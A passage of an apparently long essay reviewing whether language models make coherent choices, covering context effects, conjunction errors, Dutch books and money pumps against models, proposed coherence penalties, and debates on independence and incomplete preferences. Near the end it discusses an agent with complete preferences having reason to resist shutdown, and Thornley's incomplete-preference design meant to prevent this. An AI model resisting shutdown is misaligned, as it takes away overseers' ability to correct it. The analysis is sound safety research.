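Sun and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife, given a sentence or two of context. The questions contained no lotteries. Five of the models were recent, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and the other seven were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models from 2025. Calling the purchase a treat instead of a routine one raised the share of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36%.

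Sun and colleagues started from a theory of human choice in which context first leads a person to classify a purchase as pleasure or practical need. The classification then changes how much attention the person pays to quality and price. The models' choices fitted the first step. Context had the largest effect on products that are neither clearly practical, as dish soap is, nor clearly for pleasure, as watercolour paints are. When the prompt included eight earlier example purchases, the average share of premium choices rose from 49% if all eight were practical to 74% if all were for pleasure.

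The second step mostly failed. To test it, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the premium version and estimated how strongly each affected the choice, for ten of the models and five kinds of context. A context of pleasure made price matter less and quality matter more, as it does in people, in only 13 of the 50 combinations (the 26% mentioned earlier). Only one of the two changes matched people in 31 combinations, and neither did in 6. If the direction of each change had been random, about a quarter of the combinations would have matched people on both.

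Sun and colleagues compared the answers of four Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't make the models less sensitive to context, and it made two of them more sensitive. It produced the human pattern in all four only when the context made it almost explicit what to focus on. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to context either. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest.

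These results show more clearly that the models differ from people than that they violate the axioms. Someone who calls a knife a treat has said something about what she wants, so a good assistant might well suggest the better knife. The gift card's effect is harder to defend, since the model is told that the buyer keeps any unspent balance.

### Probabilities from GPT-5

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, the questions from the election study described earlier. They ran 553 sessions, each using the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants. The model gave 78 estimates per session and could see only the last seven questions and its answers, a limit that roughly imitated human memory.

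| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 100% and the sum for "Biden wins" and "Trump wins" | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The near-perfect sums are less impressive than they look. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 estimated Trump's chance in Ohio, any earlier answer about Biden in Ohio was still in its context, and it only had to subtract that answer from 100%. By the fourteenth question, none of the answers about single states were still in its context.

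This probably explains the remaining errors as well. Suppose GPT-5's later answers agreed with one another but had drifted from its first ones. If it first gave Trump a 50% chance of winning Ohio and later gave him 55% for winning both Ohio and Missouri, it made a conjunction error of 5 points. A coherent later answer to "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" would then be 45%, 5 points below its original 50% for Biden in Ohio. Each error with "and" would come with an equal error with "or". The two error rates are almost identical, and the sizes of the two errors had a correlation of 0.97 across sessions, compared with 0.03 among people. If this explanation is right, letting the model see all its answers would remove most of the errors.

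### Cautious bids and copied biases

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite. Yet people usually offer only a few dollars to play.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for their highest bid to play a coin-toss game. The newest were from spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and most had reasoning switched off. With some randomness in the answers, 26 of the 28 gave a finite bid, and the median was $10, similar to cautious human bids. When the game was limited to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21, 26 of the models bid in line with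 that figure.

Limiting the game can only make it worse, since the player loses the largest prizes and gains nothing. But at least about a dozen models must have bid more for the limited game than for the full one. No expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would do that, however risk-averse. The models seem to have calculated the answer when it was finite and otherwise given a number that sounded reasonable.

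A model may also pick up such numbers from text about people. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, with two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, because 12 is more than 11, but the models still favoured payments in Tenits.

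Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, whose average estimates ranged from 1.07 (almost none) to 1.96 (losses count nearly double). The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed, although the research describes it as a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which weakens this as evidence of mimicry. In another study without that instruction, the models also showed loss aversion after reading about an experiment in which most people showed it.

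### Why the results conflict

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that reasoning helps when a model can calculate an answer, as it can for a lottery with stated odds. With a knife described in a sentence, the model has no formula to apply, and more reasoning may only lead it to elaborate on the context. The St. Petersburg results fit this explanation well, because the same models changed their behaviour as soon as the game had a finite expected value.

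Two studies provide some evidence against this explanation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, ran a large set of psychological and economic tests on older models and found them more rational in concrete scenarios than in abstract ones. However, many of those tests have correct answers, as logic problems do, unlike a choice between two knives. The portfolio study stated every expected return outright, and the models still gave up some of that return to avoid risk.

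The studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. *Sparks of Rationality* used small models and looked for contradictions, whereas Sun and colleagues included much larger ones and looked for differences from people. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same decision in two forms, each with and without reasoning. For example, the first form could present parcel insurance as a $6 payment against a 1% chance of losing $500, and the second could present it as an ordinary checkout option with those figures in the small print. If the explanation is right, reasoning should help much more with the first form.

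None of these studies covers the models the leading companies have released since the summer of 2026. The effect of reasoning suggests that newer models will do better on explicit lotteries and probabilities. The results on context give less reason to expect improvement there.

### Incoherence that others can exploit

An inconsistent agent can lose money to anyone who notices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who exploited language models in two ways. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the model accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the model prefers to make, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Chadwick and colleagues also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards to remove the inconsistencies. (Whether this kind of argument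 shows that an agent must obey the axioms is a separate question.)

*Sparks of Rationality* reports behavior that a trader might be able to exploit as a money pump. People who own a mug usually ask more for it than they would have paid, but the models named lower selling prices than buying prices. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $12, a trader could earn $4 on every round.

### Scoring coherence

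Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes measuring inconsistencies in language models' choices and training the models to avoid them. The idea relies on representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some utility function, probability or both could explain them. A model that passes a complete set of checks therefore can't fail any other check of the same kind on the same answers. The checks need no answer key or human raters, so a developer can generate as many questions as the budget allows.

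For probabilities, Andrews uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, by which a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 if not. The last condition limits the total stake to $1. A negative stake means the bettor sells the bet to the model.

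Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. The bettor does best to sell it both bets with stakes of 50 cents:

- A ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains costs the model 0.6 × 50 = 30 cents.
- A ticket that pays 50 cents if it doesn't rain costs the model 0.5 × 50 = 25 cents.

The model pays 55 cents and gets 50 back in either case, so the bettor earns 5 cents and the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is also the smallest possible value for the largest change to any one probability when making the set coherent. Here, both probabilities are lowered by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

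For two complementary events, the penalty is half the gap between the sum of their reported probabilities and 1. On such pairs, the people in the election study would score about 0.12 on average, and GPT-5 would score almost zero. The rain model could also score zero by reporting 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every day, even if it rained only once a month.

Andrews's second penalty applies to purchases. Suppose a model has $10, tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and it buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. When the two prices are swapped, it buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8. The first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function that values extra tea or coffee can explain both. The penalty measures how much the budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction, which is 20% here, or 0.2.

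Andrews cites a 2023 experiment of this type in which budgets had to be shrunk by less than 0.3% on average to make GPT-3.5's choices consistent, a smaller adjustment than people's choices required. But the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so it had few chances to detect inconsistency. A later study found that assigning models a role such as "economist" made their choices considerably less consistent.

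The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget, at several sets of prices, between assets that each pay out in only one state of the world, such as rain or sun. The test is whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain all its purchases. A model with coherent probabilities can still fail if it says that rain is likely but bets as though it weren't. Andrews found no study that had run this test on a language model.

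What counts as an error also depends on the choice of theorem. The third penalty would apply to ambiguity aversion, which some developers might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews notes that tests exist for weaker standards, including maxmin expected utility, and a developer could use one of those instead.

A test should include differently worded versions of the same question and penalize a model whose answer depends on the wording. Many of the context effects in the shopping study would then count as errors, unless the developer decided that the context had changed what the buyer wanted. The developer has to judge which descriptions are equivalent, because a theorem can't settle that.

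Andrews doesn't report training a model with these penalties. Other work he cites gives some reason for optimism, because more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and training models on the outcomes of their forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent.

Andrews stresses that coherence does not guarantee good behaviour. A model that satisfies every axiom acts as if it had definite beliefs and goals, but both could be terrible. He cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Later tests found much more inconsistency. Making a model more coherent could help it pursue a harmful goal more effectively, so developers have to choose the goals separately. Buchanan and Foster show that this is possible for at least one simple preference. They fine-tuned a Llama model towards two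 different levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target in each case.

### Adviser or stand-in

Companies and researchers use language models both to advise people and to stand in for them, for example as simulated customers or survey respondents. An adviser should give the same answer when the order of the options changes and should not rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. A model standing in for people should make such errors about as often as people do, so training that improves a model for one use can make it worse for the other.

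Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five older models with 360 people. In one task, a coin was hidden under one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet on the colour of that box. People staked little when the colours were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked about 90% whatever the split and earned more than people. Their strategy came close to maximising the score, but an economist who used them to predict how people respond to better odds would wrongly predict almost no change in their stakes.

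Asking a model to act like a person makes its responses only a little more human-like. When given people's ages and home states, GPT-5 made less than a third as many conjunction errors as those people did. When Huang and colleagues added "Imagine you are a human" to variants of the St. Petersburg game, the number of response patterns they classed as human-like rose from 13 to 27 out of 112. Stronger instructions can make a model's behaviour more extreme than a person's. In *Sparks of Rationality*, a model told to act mildly afraid refused every gamble, however favourable, which frightened people don't do.

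An assistant often needs both abilities at once. To help someone decide whether to insure a parcel, it should calculate the value of the insurance correctly while expecting her to overweight a small chance of loss. It is probably safer to train one model to advise and fit another to human choices. A developer could also try to do both in one model, since Andrews recommends checking coherence only within a fixed role. The penalty would then apply when the model acts as a forecaster but not when it plays a customer. Nobody has yet shown that training one role this way would leave the other unchanged.

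## Whether an artificial agent should obey the axioms

Experiments on people can't settle how a machine ought to choose. The usual reason for making an agent obey the axioms is that a money pump or a Dutch book could otherwise lead it into a sure loss. The money pump and Dutch book arguments both depend on premises that an engineer may have reason to reject.

### The pump for cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone choosing between three academic jobs in 1955:

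- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because she would give up $500 for each step up in prestige. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is worth more to her than the difference in prestige between them. A dean who has given her contract A can charge her $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

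This wouldn't work on someone who knew which offers were coming. She would see that taking B leads back to A at a further cost, so she would stop at C, which she prefers to A. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, he offers to swap A for C. She would accept C at the end, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, she is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays to keep a contract she could have kept for nothing.

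The argument needs several premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Anyone who prefers X to Y would give up at least a little money to get X.
- A rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
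- If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational everywhere.

Few people want an agent with cyclic preferences, so the premises matter more when Gustafsson extends the argument to independence.

### Changing course after a lucky draw

Take an agent that values money in proportion to its amount and uses rank-dependent utility, with a probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome counting as (p + p²)/2. This weighting is cautious because it makes every chance short of certainty count for less. The agent makes both of the usual choices in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais pair:

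| Option | Weight of the prize | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.72 | $2,880 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.156 | $469 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.12 | $480 |

Now suppose that a draw comes first, with a 75% chance that the agent gets nothing and the game ends. Otherwise the agent chooses between the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives it a 20% chance of $4,000, and planning to take the sure sum gives it a 25% chance of $3,000. It therefore plans to gamble. If the game continues after the draw, it prefers the sure $3,000 and will pay up to $120 to switch.

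A trader can profit from this. The agent starts with a ticket for the sure sum, payable if it survives the draw. The trader charges $10 to swap it for a ticket for the gamble and then, if the agent survives, $100 to swap back. The agent ends up $110 worse off if it survives and $10 worse off if it doesn't.

An agent that foresees its later choices can still lose money. In Gustafsson's version, the agent starts with the ticket for the gamble and knows that it will get a free offer to switch after the draw. It would accept, so its ticket amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, which it values at $469. It will pay $10 now to remove the later offer, because it values the original ticket at $470 even after the payment. But it could have kept that ticket for free by refusing to switch.

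### Changing course after news about the urn

The maxmin agent has a similar problem with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The agent picks red or black, and wins $100 if the ball drawn is either that colour or yellow. If q, the probability of black, can again be anything from 0 to 2/3, the agent values black-or-yellow at $67 and red-or-yellow at $33, so it picks black.

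It then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every probability in its set by Bayes' rule:

- P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1
- P(black | not yellow) = q / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

In the worst case, a bet on red is now worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the agent prefers to switch to red. If the ball had been yellow, it would have won with either colour. Switching therefore turns its original bet into a bet on red or yellow, which it had rejected.

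A smaller set of priors doesn't necessarily help. If the agent is sure that there are at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls, it still prefers black-or-yellow beforehand and red afterwards, by 3/7 to 2/5. A rectangular set would remove the reversal, but it would also make black-or-yellow worth zero, so the agent would no longer have Ellsberg's preferences.

Gustafsson's argument against Ellsberg's preferences uses a coin toss instead of news about the ball. The agent holds a ticket that wins on red or yellow if a fair coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. This ticket has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. After heads, the agent would pay up to $33 to exchange red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow. After tails, it would pay up to $33 to exchange black for red. Together, these exchanges produce a ticket for black-or-yellow on heads and red on tails, which also has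 a 50% chance of winning. The agent will therefore pay whichever way the coin lands, even though, judged before the toss, paying doesn't improve its chance of winning.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose preferences change in this way can handle the problem in three ways. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry the plan out, and decides again at each step. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan it would actually follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

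| Agent | Draw | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | pays to plan the gamble, then pays to switch back | picks black, then pays to switch to red |
| Sophisticated | pays up to $11 to remove the chance to switch | pays up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow |
| Resolute | gambles, although it now values the sure sum at $120 more | keeps black, although it now values red at $33 more |

*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that defends the Allais choices, explains why every way of violating independence has a drawback. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it is dynamically consistent, meaning that it carries out the plan that was best at the start, and chooses only by what can still happen. An agent that violates independence must therefore fail at least one of these conditions. The naive and sophisticated agents fail the first, while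 the resolute agent fails the second because it lets its choice depend on risks that are already past.

The essay treats sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan. Gustafsson's version of the draw shows that they are not immune, at least if paying for something one could have had for free counts as being pumped. Resolute choice stops the pumps, and the essay compares it to keeping any commitment that has become burdensome.

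Gustafsson replies that nobody has satisfactorily explained how a resolute agent works. If it still prefers to switch but doesn't, it acts against its preferences. If making the plan changes its preferences, the original ones were defective. If it values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it cares about something that no longer matters. If making the plan physically prevents it from switching, it had an extra option at the start, and one can change the example to remove that option or make it not worth taking.

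That last reply is weaker for machines than for people, because the extra option is normally available and easy to implement. An engineer can compute a policy once and install it so that it is never recalculated. The infra-Bayesian agent described earlier has something similar built in. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it still counts the $100 that it would have won on yellow, so it continues to prefer black.

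Resolute choice also has practical drawbacks. Two agents with identical preferences can face the same choice between $3,000 and the gamble, and the one that has just survived the draw will gamble while the other takes the sure sum. Anyone supervising them would have to know their histories to predict this. The designer also has to decide when the plan begins. Most agents have survived many earlier risks, and counting more or fewer of them can change what the agent does now. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because outcomes that can no longer happen add the same amount to the expected utility of every option.

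### Why step-by-step planning breaks down

Planning algorithms usually work backwards. They find the best action at the last step, replace that step with its value, and move to the step before. This is valid for expected total reward, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what might have happened elsewhere.

In the draw example, the recursion first compares $3,000 with $2,880 and chooses the sure sum. It then values the whole game at $469, although a plan worth $480 is available. The result is the sophisticated agent's plan, which is not the best one by the agent's own standard. This happens because an outcome's decision weight depends on its rank among all the outcomes, including those in other branches.

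In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) designed algorithms for agents that maximise a prospect-theoretic value, and applied them to traffic signals. They identified two difficulties: the agent must estimate the whole distribution of its total reward, not just the average, and its best policy may involve choosing actions at random.

Randomising can help even when utility is proportional to money. With Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function (γ = 0.61), a 10% chance of $100 is worth $18.60 and a 30% chance of $50 is worth $15.90. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of $50, which is worth $19.60. The function rises so steeply near zero that two small chances of different prizes are worth more than one larger chance of either.

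Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best policy generally depends on the time and the reward accumulated so far, as well as the current state. For example, a loss-averse agent with the usual value function and unweighted probabilities refuses an even chance of winning or losing $50 when it has broken even so far, but accepts the same bet when it is $100 behind. Lepel and Barakat prove that the state, the time and the accumulated reward are all the agent needs when rewards are a fixed function of states and actions.

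Their method doesn't use the recursion at all. It adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π directly, by following the gradient of the objective J:

∇J(θ) = E[φ(R) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here R is the total reward in one run of the task, and the sum covers each action aₜ given the history hₜ. Ordinary policy gradient methods have R itself in place of φ(R), so they make the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. If all rewards are gains and utility equals reward, then

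φ(R) = ∫₀ᴿ w′(P(R′ > z)) dz

where R′ is the reward of another run and w′ is the slope of the weighting function. With the cautious weighting used for the draw, w′(p) = ½ + p. A dollar that nearly every run earns therefore counts about one and a half times, and a dollar that hardly any run earns counts about half. To estimate φ, the algorithm collects a batch of runs and ranks them by reward.

Lepel and Barakat prove that the method converges to a policy that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best policy. They also assume that the designer knows the utility and weighting functions, for instance from surveys of the people the agent will serve. The data needed to estimate the gradient grow only with the logarithm of the number of policy parameters, an advantage over earlier methods that estimated it without this formula.

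An agent trained in this way is effectively resolute, because training evaluates complete runs from the beginning and the agent then follows the resulting policy. If a developer let it replan halfway through with the same objective, the reversal could return.

### Caring about the whole gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that preferences like those of the cautious agent are rational. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent has a utility function, probabilities and a risk function, which plays the same mathematical role as the weighting function in rank-dependent utility. She interprets the risk function as the way the agent trades a better worst case against a chance of doing very well, not as a distortion. In her view, rationality doesn't require a particular trade-off, just as it doesn't require particular tastes.

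*On The Independence Axiom* makes a similar case. A sure million guarantees a minimum that any gamble would remove, whereas someone who will probably get nothing anyway has no such guarantee to lose. The essay argues that an agent may reasonably care about features of the whole distribution of outcomes, because a single agent faces all of it. I find this persuasive for an important choice that an agent makes once. It explains why someone might want such preferences, but it doesn't remove the disadvantages of acting on them over time.

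The case for the cautious rule is also less persuasive for a machine that makes the same kind of choice many times. Suppose the cautious agent faces 100 independent choices between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Considering them one at a time, it takes the sure sum every time and earns $300,000. Always gambling would earn $320,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $16,000. The agent's own cautious weighting values that at about $315,500, so it should always gamble if it considers all 100 choices together. A developer who applies the cautious rule to each decision separately therefore gets an agent whose work as a whole is worse by that same rule.

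### Incomplete preferences

An agent can also make the Allais choices by keeping independence and dropping completeness. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes how the philosopher Isaac Levi allowed an agent's probabilities and utilities to be indeterminate. As an invented example, suppose the agent hasn't settled whether $3,000 is worth 75% or 85% as much to it as $4,000. In both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices, the safer option has the higher expected utility if the figure is above 80%, and the riskier one does if it is below. The agent therefore has no preference in either choice and must decide on some other ground. If it compares the worst outcomes, it takes the sure $3,000 in choice 1. In choice 2 the worst outcome of both options is nothing, so it can choose the option with the larger prize.

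Every utility function the agent considers satisfies independence, so its choices don't reveal a violation. As Helzner points out, choices between pairs of options can't by themselves show whether independence or completeness has failed. The same difficulty affects the data developers use to align AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that raters normally have to prefer one answer or the other, and that this can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational.

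Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Thornley (2023) illustrates this in *There are no coherence theorems* with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone is indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg should make her choose the egg. If she can't rank them, the dollar may make no difference.

This makes a money pump possible. She could swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back, without acting against any preference. But nothing forces her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would then refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. Thornley proves that this policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers and her own choices.

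Gustafsson has a pump that does force a loss, provided that the agent avoids steps that might lead to one. It pays a small sum at the start to avoid a position from which it might, without acting against any preference, end up paying more. Thornley's policy blocks this too, because it rules out the bad choices that the agent was guarding against. Gustafsson's answer is separability: once the egg is gone, having turned it down is no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar. That may show that refusing isn't rationally required, but a developer only needs an agent that does refuse. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a rule of this kind protects naive and sophisticated agents from choosing plans that are worse than another available plan. (For naive agents facing uncertainty, the proof requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.)

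Thornley also argues that Gustafsson's case for the other axioms fails without completeness. This is true of the full independence axiom, but Gustafsson has a separate argument, which doesn't assume completeness, against strictly preferring X to Y and then strictly reversing that preference when both are mixed with the same lottery. That argument still applies to the cautious agent in the draw. It doesn't apply to Levi's agent because that agent has no strict preference in either choice.

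Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They picture such an agent as two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. The first likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The second likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom and could get there by way of anchovy, but they may stay stuck with mushroom because the first person vetoes anchovy. If each gives up a veto with a suitably chosen probability, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and once neither can gain more this way, the pair behaves like a single utility maximiser.

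The gain depends on the pair judging each trade without looking ahead. If they knew a swap for pepperoni would follow, they could accept anchovy temporarily and keep their preferences incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd to assume that people plan ahead when making contracts but not when trading. They suggest redoing the argument with values that include future trades, but don't provide a full proof.

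The dispute matters because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that willingly shut down. An agent with complete preferences would have to value running longer and shutting down exactly equally, and the slightest advantage to either would give it a reason to resist shutdown or seek it. A gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one option nor values the two equally, could survive small changes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also examines whether the protective rule would gradually close such gaps. When the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead and chance plays no part, the rule can close gaps only if new options appear, and even then there is a permanent limit on how many it can close.

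### What exploitation arguments imply about advanced AI

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that some writers on AI safety have cited to argue that an agent must maximise expected utility or else accept avoidable losses, and found none that proves this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves losses. The complete class theorem shows that a policy no other policy beats must maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

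Dutch-book arguments do concern losses. De Finetti's theorem, which Andrews turned into a training penalty, covers an agent's probabilities at one time, and a related argument covers how it updates them. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities can still have Allais preferences. They also assume that the agent will take either side of a bet at a single price. The maxmin agent doesn't meet this assumption, because it would pay nothing for a $100 ticket on black, would want at least $67 to sell one, and declines to bet at prices in between.

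Money pumps support the claim better, but they are arguments about rationality. For Gustafsson, being exploitable in any possible situation counts against an agent, however unlikely the situation is, whereas a developer can ask how often it will happen. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Exploiters can also use fraud or better information against expected-utility maximisers, so developers may protect their systems more by working on those threats. The risk of money pumps still isn't negligible, because an exploiter can profit more from finding an inconsistency that thousands of copies of a system share. Researchers have already constructed money pumps against language models.

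Competition and training may therefore push advanced systems to behave more like expected-utility maximisers in situations where inconsistency causes large losses. This prediction is weaker than the one the theorems were supposed to support, and it doesn't cover how the systems would behave in other situations.

We could infer little about what a system will do even from the stronger prediction. The job candidate who pays $60 to get her own contract back could be maximising a utility function that assigns contract A a higher value after three swaps than before the first. The same problem of unrestricted redescription arose with regret and the Allais pair. Gustafsson avoids it by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, but this is a standard for judging agents, and a real system may not meet it. To predict a system's choices, we need evidence about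 which outcomes its training has led it to distinguish and how much it values them.
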